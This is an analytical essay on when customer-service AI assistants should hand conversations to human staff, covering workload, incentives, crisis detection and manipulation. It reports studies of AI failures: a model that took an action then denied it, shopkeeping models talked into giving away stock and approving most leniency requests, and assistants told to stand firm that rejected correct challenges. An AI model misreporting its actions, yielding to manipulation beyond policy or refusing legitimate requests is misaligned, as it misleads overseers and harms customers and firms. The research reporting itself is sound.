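| People answer everyone | 700 | 300 | 6,400 min | 6.4 min |
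| People answer only the handovers | 50 | 150 | 2,000 min | 10 min |

Each agent now finishes six conversations an hour instead of nine, although nobody is working more slowly. A manager who kept the old target would conclude that the team had got worse.

The assistant has removed 80 per cent of the conversations but only 69 per cent of the work. If the retailer had expected both to fall by 80 per cent, it would have planned for 1,280 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 21 agents. The remaining work actually occupies 33, and the retailer needs several more to keep the queue short.

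### Angry customers take more time

In *Emotional Load in Service Systems*, Altman (2021) used software to score the emotion in 141,654 chats between customers and human agents. The agents handled an average of 2.3 chats at once.

| Customer's mood | Agent's time per chat | Customers per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7.6 min | 18.4 |
| Neutral | 11.1 min | 12.6 |
| Negative | 15.7 min | 8.9 |

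These averages could arise because angry customers have harder problems, so Altman also compared messages within the same chat, where the problem and the agent stay the same. When a customer's message was one point more positive, the agent replied about 21 per cent sooner. Most of this effect came from positive messages, which agents answered 15 per cent faster than neutral ones. They took only slightly longer to answer negative messages than neutral ones.

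Angry customers seem to take up time mainly because their chats are longer. Chats that opened with a negative message lasted about three and a half turns longer than those with a neutral opening, and the average chat had ten turns. Harder problems may still explain part of the difference, because the comparison is between separate chats.

The journal version, *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?*, describes a vicious circle in which negative customers slow agents down, and slow replies and long chats make customers more negative. An assistant can start this circle by frustrating a customer before handing her over.

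Altman estimated that if 10 per cent of messages turned from neutral to negative, the contact centre would need 4.4 per cent more agents. When agents are already busy, even a small increase in work can make customers wait much longer. If the retailer's conversations took 4.4 per cent longer at a handover rate of 22 per cent, the average wait would rise from about a minute and a half to more than four minutes.

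A firm can account for customers' mood when it assigns work. Altman calculates that three neutral messages are as much work as 2.5 negative ones, so an agent who usually has three chats open should have fewer after accepting an angry customer. Teams that receive many such customers also need lower hourly targets. The agents in Altman's study wrote about 4 per cent more to negative customers than to neutral ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found that agents put in less effort after emotional handovers. Message length is an imperfect measure of effort, so the two results may not conflict.

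### How agents feel about working with AI

AI can also make agents' work more pleasant. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked staff at the meal company whose agents received suggested replies to rate their happiness on a seven-point scale at the end of each day. The company gave chat agents the software on random dates but didn't offer it for phone calls or emails.

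Agents who worked only in chat became about 2.1 points happier, a large change. Those who also worked in other channels became about 1.1 points less happy overall. They seemed to enjoy the software on chat days, and their mood dropped when they worked without it. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that the software had raised these agents' expectations of the job.

The software also made very positive days less common. Agents said in interviews that they found solving customers' problems rewarding, and choosing from suggested replies may have reduced that satisfaction. An assistant that answers customers itself could have a similar effect if it never hands over the problems agents can solve quickly. The experiment didn't test this, because the software only helped agents who were already handling the conversation.

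A larger study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 support agents at a business software company as it gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced ones resolved 30 per cent more. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

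Customers who ask for a manager are requesting a further handover, often because they doubt the agent's competence. The tool made agents more competent, which reduced these requests. Fewer new employees left, too. But the most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. A firm might therefore get the most from such a tool by giving it to newer staff who receive handovers and letting experienced staff ignore it.

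Australia's Finance Sector Union interviewed workers in banking, insurance and pensions for a 2026 report. According to the union's account in Communist Party of Australia's *Finance workers* (2026), AI had given customers false information, and frontline staff had to correct the errors and deal with the customers' frustration. Most of the workers saw benefits in AI but complained of rushed introductions and little or no training. The union is campaigning for stricter regulation, and interviews can't measure how common these problems are. Still, a firm that counted only the conversations its assistant finished would miss the extra work these workers described.

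### What the receiving agent needs to know

A good summary can spare agents some of this extra work. It should give the request, the progress so far and a suggested next step, separate claims from facts, and list any payments or promises. In the boots dispute, "Customer unhappy with refund for worn boots" presents the disputed point as a fact. It would be more useful to write that the customer says she never wore the boots outdoors, that nobody has checked when she took her photographs, and that the assistant has not promised or paid anything. The record of payments and promises should come from the shop's own systems and the transcript where possible, since some models in the AgentAbstain tests took an action and then denied it.

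*Understanding-First AI Engineering* argues that a simplification must keep the relationships that matter for its intended use, and that different recipients need to understand different things. The agent deciding whether to give a refund needs to know that the photographs contradict the warehouse's note. A technician investigating why the warehouse keeps mislabelling returns would need the return number and the time of the inspection instead.

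An agent can receive a good summary without understanding it. Finding an explanation clear, or even giving a correct answer, isn't enough to show understanding, so a button marked "I have read the notes" would prove very little. The paper proposes a "tested handover" as one possible design, but its only examples are hypothetical and come from outside customer service.

In a live chat, the agent's first message could serve as the test: "You're disputing the €50 because your photos show clean soles. I'm comparing them with the warehouse's note now." The customer can correct any mistake before the agent acts on it. But an agent could paraphrase the notes without thinking, so the agent's next actions are better evidence. The firm could also count how often agents ask for information that the summary already contains. If this happens often, the summaries may be too long, or the agents may have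 learned not to trust them.

### A bank that rewarded fewer transfers

Human agents also make handover decisions, and their pay can affect those decisions. Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021), in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, studied a US bank's call centre where agents could pass customers to a specialist. Some agents transferred 3.8 per cent of calls about access to online banking, and others transferred 36.9 per cent. Unless some agents received much harder calls, a customer's chance of reaching a specialist depended heavily on which agent answered.

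In April 2018, the bank introduced a scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts. It encouraged them to transfer long problems quickly and discouraged them from transferring short ones. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6 per cent in the six months before the change to 8.9 per cent in the six months after. Rates among the roughly 15 per cent of agents who transferred most didn't fall in the same way.

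The bank had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the drop. The transfer rate also can't show whether the scorecard prevented needless handovers or necessary ones. The researchers built a model of how people respond to such incentives and tested it in two experiments.

### What should a gatekeeper do?

In the model, an agent's first attempt at a problem takes time *t*₁ and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the agent can transfer the customer or make a second attempt, which takes time *t*₂ and always works. Each solved problem earns a reward *r*, and each transfer costs a penalty *c*. When another customer is always waiting, an agent who transfers after every failed first attempt earns

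(*pr* − (1 − *p*)*c*) / *t*₁

per unit of time, and an agent who always continues earns

*r* / (*t*₁ + (1 − *p*)*t*₂).

In the first experiment, *r* was 100 points, *p* was 0.5 and *t*₁ was 10. Without a penalty, transferring earned 5 points per unit of time. If the second attempt took 30 units, continuing earned only 4, so people should have transferred. If it took 15 units, continuing earned 5.7, so they should have continued. The two options earned the same at 20 units. A penalty of 10 points raised this break-even point to about 24 units, so it should have discouraged transfers only when the second attempt was fairly short.

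### People overreact to penalties

Hathaway and colleagues analysed the choices of 273 people recruited online. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the money at stake, they compared groups for whom transferring was about equally profitable, with and without a penalty.

| How much more transferring earned than continuing | Transfer rate, no penalty | Transfer rate, penalty |
|---|---|---|
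| About 25% more | 68% | 66% |
| 12.5% more | 65% | 55% |
| 10 to 12.5% less | 36% | 29% |

Transfer rates were lower with the penalty, especially when the choice was close, although they should have been almost the same because the stakes in each row were. If transferring and continuing paid exactly the same, the penalty would cut the transfer rate by an estimated 14 percentage points.

People made the best choice about two thirds of the time with or without a penalty, but the penalty shifted their mistakes towards keeping customers they should have transferred.

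The overreaction was stronger among people who had done badly on questions about the rules, and it almost disappeared when the right choice was worth much more. Neither dislike of losing points nor short-sightedness fully explained it. Hathaway and colleagues think people who found the calculation difficult followed a simple rule of avoiding the penalty instead.

In the second experiment, 121 people could see whether another customer was waiting for them. When the second attempt took 30 units, the best policy was to transfer only if somebody was waiting. Participants transferred 65 per cent of customers when somebody was waiting and 40 per cent when nobody was. They made many mistakes, but after allowing for the stakes, the queue didn't bias them in either direction.

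This suggests that a firm should show agents how busy the service is rather than penalize them for transfers. But participants saw only their own queue, and in the congestion models agents should transfer less when there is also a queue for the specialists. The firm would need to test whether its staff can weigh both queues. Participants also spent only 15 to 18 minutes on the task, and experienced agents might learn to judge a penalty better.

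### Do containment targets have the same effect?

A containment target also counts each handover against the people responsible for the assistant, but not each missed handover. In the queue example, the retailer handed over 23 per cent of conversations at a threshold of 0.70, and each cut of 0.02 lowered that rate by one percentage point. If managers demand a containment rate of 82 per cent, the threshold has to fall to 0.60. The retailer would then be treating an $8 human contact as if it cost $12, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

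Contracts that pay per resolution can create a similar incentive for the company that supplies the assistant. Suppose a vendor charges the retailer $1 for every resolved conversation, and the contract counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for a person. The vendor is paid when a customer gives up but not when the assistant hands over, so it earns most by making handovers as rare as possible.

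The contract moves the retailer's best threshold in the opposite direction, from 0.70 up to 0.725, because each handover now saves the retailer the $1 fee. This widens the gap between what the retailer wants and what the vendor is paid for.

It therefore matters who controls the settings. Dada and colleagues interviewed people at BlackBeltHelp and report that developers compare costs and benefits to limit how many attempts a chatbot makes before a transfer. If the vendor bases that comparison on its own revenue, the assistant may make a third or fourth attempt that the retailer's customers don't want.

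Changing the definition of a resolution would help. If the contract pays only for problems that were really solved, and the vendor also pays the retailer *k* dollars for each one that wasn't, the vendor earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

dollars by keeping a conversation and nothing by handing it over. At *k* = $2.33, the vendor should hand over below a threshold of 0.70, as the retailer wants. If half of the failures never come to light and the vendor still collects $1 for each of them, *k* has to be $5.67. The retailer would need to check a random sample of conversations to find out how many failures it is missing.

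A flat fee per conversation would remove the vendor's reason to avoid handovers but also much of its reason to improve the assistant. The retailer could instead keep the pay-per-resolution contract and set the handover threshold itself.

The participants in the experiments overreacted to these incentives because the calculation was hard, but a vendor can calculate exactly what a contract rewards and adjust the assistant to match. A badly written definition could therefore do more harm than a penalty of the same size. If a vendor also earns money by keeping customers away from human agents, and those agents lose their bonuses when they call in a specialist, both incentives make it harder for a customer with a difficult problem to reach one.

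### What happened at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, froze hiring outside engineering in December 2023 and launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology soon after. According to eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, the chatbot was helping with two thirds of customer service requests by May 2024 and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

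In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost when judging its service. He wanted customers to know there would "be always a human if you want", according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. Many headlines described this as a retreat from AI.

Klarna retreated from AI customer service only slightly, if at all. Fortune (2025) reported that it had taken on two freelance agents and was testing a scheme that let people work from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours. Klarna intended the scheme to replace a few thousand outsourced agents, so it would change who did the human work without necessarily adding to it. Within days, Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, was disputing the headlines. In OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he says that Klarna is giving AI more customer service work, not less.

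Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026, Klarna claimed its chatbot did the work of 800 full-time agents. Siemiatkowski expected the company's total workforce to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 as people left and weren't replaced.

We can't tell from these figures whether Klarna hands over the right conversations. The technology writer Gergely Orosz independently tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited help documents and quickly passed him to human support, which doesn't suggest that it was keeping customers from human agents. The comparison with full-time agents may also mislead. The retailer's assistant handles 800 conversations an hour, most of them simple, and does the work of 73 busy agents. If we assumed that the conversations were of average length, we would overestimate the figure at 85.

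### What happened at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of them were tied to a new AI voice bot on the bank's customer inquiry line. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching its staff.

The union's members disagreed, saying in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank wouldn't be open about call volumes.

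The bank then reversed the 45 cuts and let the affected staff choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs. The details about overtime come from the union, which was in dispute with the bank, but the bank's admission supports the union's main complaint.

The reversal didn't end job cuts or automation at the bank. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports later job cuts among technology staff, and The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) says the bank's cuts are expected to total 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026. Those cuts aren't evidence about the voice bot, because the bank has also been criticised for moving work abroad. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes plans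 to extend an AI system that connects customers to appropriate support.

Even if the voice bot had reduced calls as the bank first believed, the number of calls would have been a poor guide to how many jobs the bank could cut. Before cutting jobs, a bank should measure the total minutes its staff spend on calls, along with overtime and waiting times, for long enough to include a busy period.

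## When should safety override the cost calculation?

The cost calculation works well for mistakes that a refund or an apology can put right, but badly for the rare conversation in which a mistake could lead to someone's death or the loss of their savings. A firm needs a fixed rule for handing over these conversations, regardless of the assistant's confidence or the length of the queue. Most of the alerts this rule triggers will be false, though, and the person who should take over often doesn't work for the firm.

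### Why an average hides the worst cases

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations at the retailer involve someone in danger. One customer mentions suicide, and another's child has swallowed a battery from a toy. The retailer's $40 cost per error does not account for these cases.

The assistant's confidence can also mislead. Suppose a customer asks how to close her account because she "won't be around next month". The question is easy, so the assistant may be 98 per cent sure of its answer, and correct, but still miss the reason to hand over, which is that she may be suicidal. The retailer can't learn from this mistake in the usual way, because it may never hear what happened to her.

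### Most alerts are false

Suppose the retailer adds a detector that flags 95 per cent of crises (its sensitivity) and ignores 98 per cent of other conversations (its specificity). It finds 95 of the 100 crises and misses five. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900 conversations, which is 1,998 false alerts. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts (4.5 per cent) are real.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages to ChatGPT showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A shop probably sees a smaller share. If ten of the retailer's 100,000 conversations were crises, under half a per cent of its alerts would be real.

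A second check on the flagged conversations helps a great deal. In the table, the second check is assumed to be as accurate as the first, with errors independent of the first's.

| | Crises found | Crises missed | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Both checks must agree | 90 | 10 | 40 | 69% |

Two language models reading the same words may well make the same mistakes, so the real improvement could be smaller. The second check also doubles the number of missed crises. A trained person reading each alert would probably miss fewer. Reading 2,093 alerts at a minute each takes about 35 hours, compared with about 350 hours if every alert led to a ten-minute conversation.

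In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe a system that a US telehealth company used to detect patient messages about crises. In October 2022, a list of crisis phrases picked out 9,795 of 102,471 patient messages, but fewer than 6 per cent of those were real crises. A statistical model then scored the 9,795 and flagged any with at least a 1 per cent chance of being a crisis. Of the flagged messages, 66 per cent were real crises, and a crisis team read them all.

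The researchers report that the system caught 97.5 per cent of crises. However, one of their tables lists 28 crises among the messages the phrase list discarded, while their error analysis lists only four. If 28 is right, the system caught just over 92 per cent. The team typically reached a crisis message 8 to 13 minutes after the patient sent it, whereas the average had previously been more than nine hours. Nearly all of the remaining delay came before the alert was posted, since the specialists usually responded to it within a minute.

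### A price, a rule or a reserved queue?

The retailer could keep the cost calculation and put a very high price on a missed crisis. If a human contact costs $8 and always prevents the harm, any price above $176 justifies handing over every alert. But five crises remain among the 97,907 conversations that the detector didn't flag, and any price above about $157,000 would justify handing over all of those too. Most people would value a life at far more than that, so the retailer would end up with an enormous queue in which the real crises would be hard to find.

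A large penalty for errors also fails to trigger a handoff when the assistant is confidently wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots how urgently the people in 112 written psychiatric cases needed care. Of the chatbots' 415 ratings of emergency cases, 23 understated the urgency, and the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23. No threshold on their stated confidence would have separated these errors from the correct answers.

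A fixed rule avoids the calculation. The retailer names the cases in advance, such as talk of suicide, a possible poisoning, a fire or a threat of violence, and the assistant must hand them to a human agent even if it could answer the customer's question. Staff can test such a rule and explain it. Customers who learn the trigger words could use them to skip the queue, but that is a minor drawback here.

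The named cases can be hard to recognise. The telehealth company's list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Systems that don't depend on a simple list can also be erratic. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, even though those results made him no safer. A firm should therefore test its rule on many wordings of the same danger, including ones with reassuring but irrelevant details.

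The retailer could also reserve some human agents for crises. At 1,000 conversations an hour, the detector produces about 21 alerts an hour. When the overall handover rate is 23 per cent, customers wait more than four minutes on average. Seven reserved agents, taking ten minutes per alert, would cut the average wait for flagged customers to 13 seconds, but they would be idle half the time. Moving flagged customers to the front of the ordinary queue would cut that wait to 12 seconds without reserving any agents.

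Speed is therefore a poor reason for a separate queue. A better reason is that some conversations need a trained person. After the second check, about 130 of the 100,000 do, or just over one an hour. A few employees could handle these between other tasks, if they can drop those tasks at once. The best arrangement for the retailer is probably a fixed rule, a quick human check of each alert, and priority access to those employees.

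### A bank's test with customers in distress

*Helping Customers in Distress* describes a NatWest system that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments and uses a fixed rule of this kind. If a separate component detects signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, it ends the automated chat and directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. If the customer has to make that call herself, this is a referral rather than a handover.

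The bank had no labelled chats to test the system on, so the researchers built about 3,000 cases from old case records and phone transcripts, with language models playing the customers. The bank's experts also tested the assistant in three rounds. With GPT-5, the assistant classified the simulated cases 30.6 per cent more accurately than the old phone menu did. The gain in the experts' tests was 16 per cent.

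Those figures concern the type of case. The handover results came from a test with a set of trigger phrases. Precision (the share of handovers that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted handovers that the system made) were both above 90 per cent. The researchers don't report how many phrases there were or what share of the test called for a handover.

That share matters because precision depends on the base rate, the proportion of conversations that need a handover. If half the test cases needed one, a system with 90 per cent precision and recall would wrongly hand over one in ten of the cases that didn't. If only one in 100 real customers needed a handover, just 8 per cent of the same system's handovers would be necessary. That might still be acceptable for a bank, since a needless call to a specialist costs far less than a customer's lost savings, but the bank would need many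 more specialists than it would estimate from the test.

Trigger phrases are also easier to detect than distress. A customer who is ashamed of believing a scammer, or who is still being coached by the scammer over the phone, may not use any of these phrases. Automated grading can't yet catch these cases reliably. When a language model gave yes-or-no ratings for empathy and likely frustration, it agreed with human experts only about 60 per cent of the time, and guessing could achieve 50. The bank would have to review real conversations, including ones the system didn't flag.

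### Who should take over in an emergency?

If a parent tells a shop's assistant that their child has swallowed a battery, the assistant should tell them to call the emergency number at once. A transfer to the shop's staff, who can't treat the child, would only cause delay. Someone with suicidal thoughts needs a trained counsellor, or an emergency service if the danger is immediate.

AI systems don't always recognise a medical emergency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised the simulated patients in Ramaswamy's study to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It recognised all the textbook emergencies, such as strokes. In one case it identified signs that a patient with asthma was starting to breathe inadequately, but discounted them because he could still speak in full sentences.

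That 52 per cent failure rate isn't a reliable guide to how assistants perform in general, because the 64 responses came from only four cases covering two conditions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same four cases on six other models. The models' advice was not urgent enough in 17 per cent of responses when they had to choose from a fixed list of answers, and in 50 per cent when they answered freely. But every free answer counted as a failure told the patient to be seen the same day.

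Many of the free answers also made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. That is sensible in a live chat, where the patient can reply, but an assistant that asks such a question should include the emergency advice in the same message in case the patient doesn't reply.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that when chatbots misjudged the urgency of psychiatric cases, they overstated it about 97 per cent of the time. Overstating urgency is the safer error, but a firm that sent all of these cases to a crisis team would soon overload it.

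Companies that run general chatbots have mostly referred people in crisis elsewhere. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote that they knew of no AI company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with human support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a compromise in which an adult user can name a friend or relative in advance. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation, ideally within an hour. If the reviewer agrees, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, but no transcript. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT always tells users when it flags a conversation for this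 review.

The human check should prevent most false alarms from reaching a relative, but an hour is too long if someone is in immediate danger. The feature also does nothing for users who haven't set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter nor several other users had been told about it, and that it didn't work in voice chats.

### What if no person is available?

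At two in the morning, the retailer may have no human agent available, leaving only its assistant to reply. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that showing a crisis number and ending the chat isn't necessarily adequate support. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots follow the example of teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians who learn to support people in crisis. A chatbot would ask directly about the danger, stay in the conversation, and help the person find a next step they can manage. It would also state its limits and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the person objects.

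For a company's assistant, this might mean:

| Situation | What to say first | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Possible medical emergency | "Call the emergency number now." | Leave questions about the order until later |
| Suicidal thoughts | "Are you in danger right now?", with the emergency number and a crisis line | Keep talking, ask what makes it hard to call, and help prepare for the call |
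| Fraud in progress | "Hang up and don't send any more money." | Freeze the card or hold the payment, which staff can reverse later |

The assistant should also tell the customer that it is automated and when the firm's staff will be back. It shouldn't leave them in a queue that nobody is answering.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at the start, nearly always in their first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped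 sooner.

Persistence alone isn't enough. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but rarely asked whether the user was safe after the subject changed. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but seldom mentioned outside help again. Only 2 per cent of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them from getting it. The chatbots that gave up soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which may make users feel less need to call someone else.

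Nobody has yet shown which of these approaches leads more people to seek help. The scripted user never explained a refusal or changed their mind, as a real person might. Asking what keeps someone from calling still seems better than repeating a phone number, because the answer may reveal another option, such as a text line for someone who can't speak freely at home.

### Could an unwanted handover do harm?

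People sometimes confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 62 per cent had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry anyone. About 21 per cent feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that going into hospital would leave their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, without care.

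In a survey of people who had already chosen to confide in AI, 22 per cent ranked an immediate connection to a person as the best way for a chatbot to respond to someone who mentions suicide, and 25 per cent ranked it last. The participants at greatest risk were the least keen on referrals and handovers. Customers of a bank or shop, who have not made that choice, may feel differently, but the survey gives firms good reason to worry that automatic handovers would silence some of the people they most need to reach.

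Suppose 100 people would tell an assistant about a crisis if it offered to transfer them to a person instead of doing so automatically, and 50 would accept. An automatic handover would reach more people only if it deterred fewer than 50 from speaking. Even then, someone who accepts help may benefit more than someone who is transferred unwillingly. We can't tell from the survey how many people an automatic handover would deter.

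Keeping everything private also has risks. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died by suicide. She might have told ChatGPT less if she had expected it to alert someone, but as it was, nobody who could have helped her knew she was suicidal.

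False alerts strengthen the privacy objection. If the retailer contacted the police or a relative after every alert from its detector, it would expose 1,998 people who were in no danger in order to reach 95 who were. With the second check, it would expose 40 people who were in no danger and reach 90 who were. A firm shouldn't tell anyone outside the conversation based on a single automated alert.

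In most cases, the assistant should offer to bring in a person and explain who would join, what they would see and what they might do. The customer who feared going into hospital might accept a counsellor after learning that calls to the service don't usually lead to hospital, if that is true. A firm should override a refusal only when a trained person judges that someone's life is in immediate danger. It should tell the customer first unless that would increase the danger, and share only what the recipient needs to help. The retailer should also keep the disclosure out of the ordinary order record so that agents handling later delivery problems don't see it.

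## Does handover make a service harder to manipulate?

Handover protects a service from manipulation if it stops a dishonest customer from trying repeatedly, and if the human agent is harder to fool than the assistant. Neither condition is guaranteed, because the customer can often start a new chat, and criminals have talked help-desk staff into giving them access. The assistant can also mislead an honest customer by steering her away from a person who could help.

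Customers can be persistent without being manipulative, and the boots customer was right to keep arguing. In their tests, Rabanser and colleagues count an assistant as manipulated if it makes an unauthorised exception after an emotional appeal, accepts a false claim of authority without checking it, or bends a rule because the customer threatens to complain.

### Why free attempts favour the manipulator

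Suppose a customer wants a refund that the retailer doesn't owe her, and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of persuading the assistant. A failed attempt takes her only a few minutes. Her chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 87 per cent for 100 attempts. If her account goes to a person after three failures, her chance of persuading the assistant falls to 6 per cent.

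She may also fool the person. If the chance of that is *q*, her total chance is

0.059 + 0.941*q*.

| Chance of fooling the person | Total chance with handover | Handover lowers the risk if she would otherwise make at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 4 attempts |
| 5% | 11% | 6 attempts |
| 20% | 25% | 15 attempts |
| 50% | 53% | 38 attempts |

Few customers would make 38 attempts, so handing them over to a gullible person could increase the retailer's losses.

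The human agent's refusal also has to be final. If the customer can open a new chat and reset the count, she could make 99 attempts on the assistant and 33 on human agents. With a 5 per cent chance of fooling each agent, she would succeed 98 per cent of the time, more often than if the retailer had never handed her over. The retailer should therefore record the count and the refusal on her account.

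The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the assistant always grants the same 2 per cent of requests and always refuses the rest, repeating a request doesn't help. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) found that simply repeating a demand never got any of seven models to break a rule about account changes, in 1,260 conversations. But a customer can also change her story. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers adapted a detailed story to the assistant's replies. Six models failed 39 per cent of these tests on average, compared with about 22 per cent under four more generic kinds of pressure.

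### A shop that gave away its stock

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, staff talked the model into giving out many discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that almost all the shop's customers qualified for the staff discount, the model announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

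Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another model acting as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive model approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with either one the shop gave up the whole price.

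Eight approvals for every refusal is an approval rate of 89 per cent. If a human agent approved false claims that often, the customer in the example would have a 90 per cent chance of getting her refund. Some of the shop's requests may have been reasonable, but the episode is still a warning against treating a handover to another model as an independent check. Both of the shop's models ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots.

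Set procedures helped more, such as requiring the shopkeeping model to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A person still checked every purchase from suppliers.

Even so, when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, they talked the model into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

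Newer models are better at business. On the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 after a simulated year of running a vending machine, compared with $10,900 for Claude Opus 4.7. But a higher balance doesn't show that a model would resist a determined customer.

Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had made the shopkeeper too generous. A firm's own instructions can have a similar effect. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a test with ambiguous returns policies, assistants told to be very helpful refused far fewer requests than those told to be direct. Depending on the model, they gave a refund or escalated the case instead.

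### How do assistants cope with pressure?

Basta and colleagues tested models as support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98 per cent of the requests from verified customers. One small model, Ministral 3B, made the change without a valid check in 58 of 672 conversations.

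Zero failures in 960 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, which would mean a 27 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts. The conversations also all concerned one kind of request.

The models in TACT-Bench did much worse, failing between 28 and 48 per cent of the tests. They had to apply a long retail policy in 17 kinds of situation, and no single signal showed what was allowed. Customers got what they wanted less often than the failure rate suggests, because a model could fail either by taking a forbidden action or by not providing the legitimate help that was still available. An assistant that refused everything or handed over needlessly could therefore fail without giving anything away.

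Telling an assistant to stand firm can hurt honest customers. In a separate test, Basta and colleagues challenged models' answers to exam questions, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. They then instructed the models to change an answer only if evidence supported it. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 11 per cent of wrong challenges from users who claimed expertise, down from 97 per cent, but it also accepted only 38 per cent of correct ones, down from 99 per cent. A retailer that gave its assistant the same tendency would turn away many customers like the one with the boots. Handover is better here if the human agent can check evidence that the assistant can't.

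### People can be deceived too

In April 2025, attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, called the entry "sophisticated impersonation" that partly involved a third party, in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* says the attackers appear to have tricked a contractor's support desk into resetting a password. Norman put the lost profit at about £300 million before insurance.

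The BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reports that hackers also targeted Co-op and Harrods within the same two weeks. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries issued an updated warning about a criminal group called Scattered Spider (CISA, 2025). According to the joint advisory (FBI, 2025), the group targets large companies and the IT help desks they hire.

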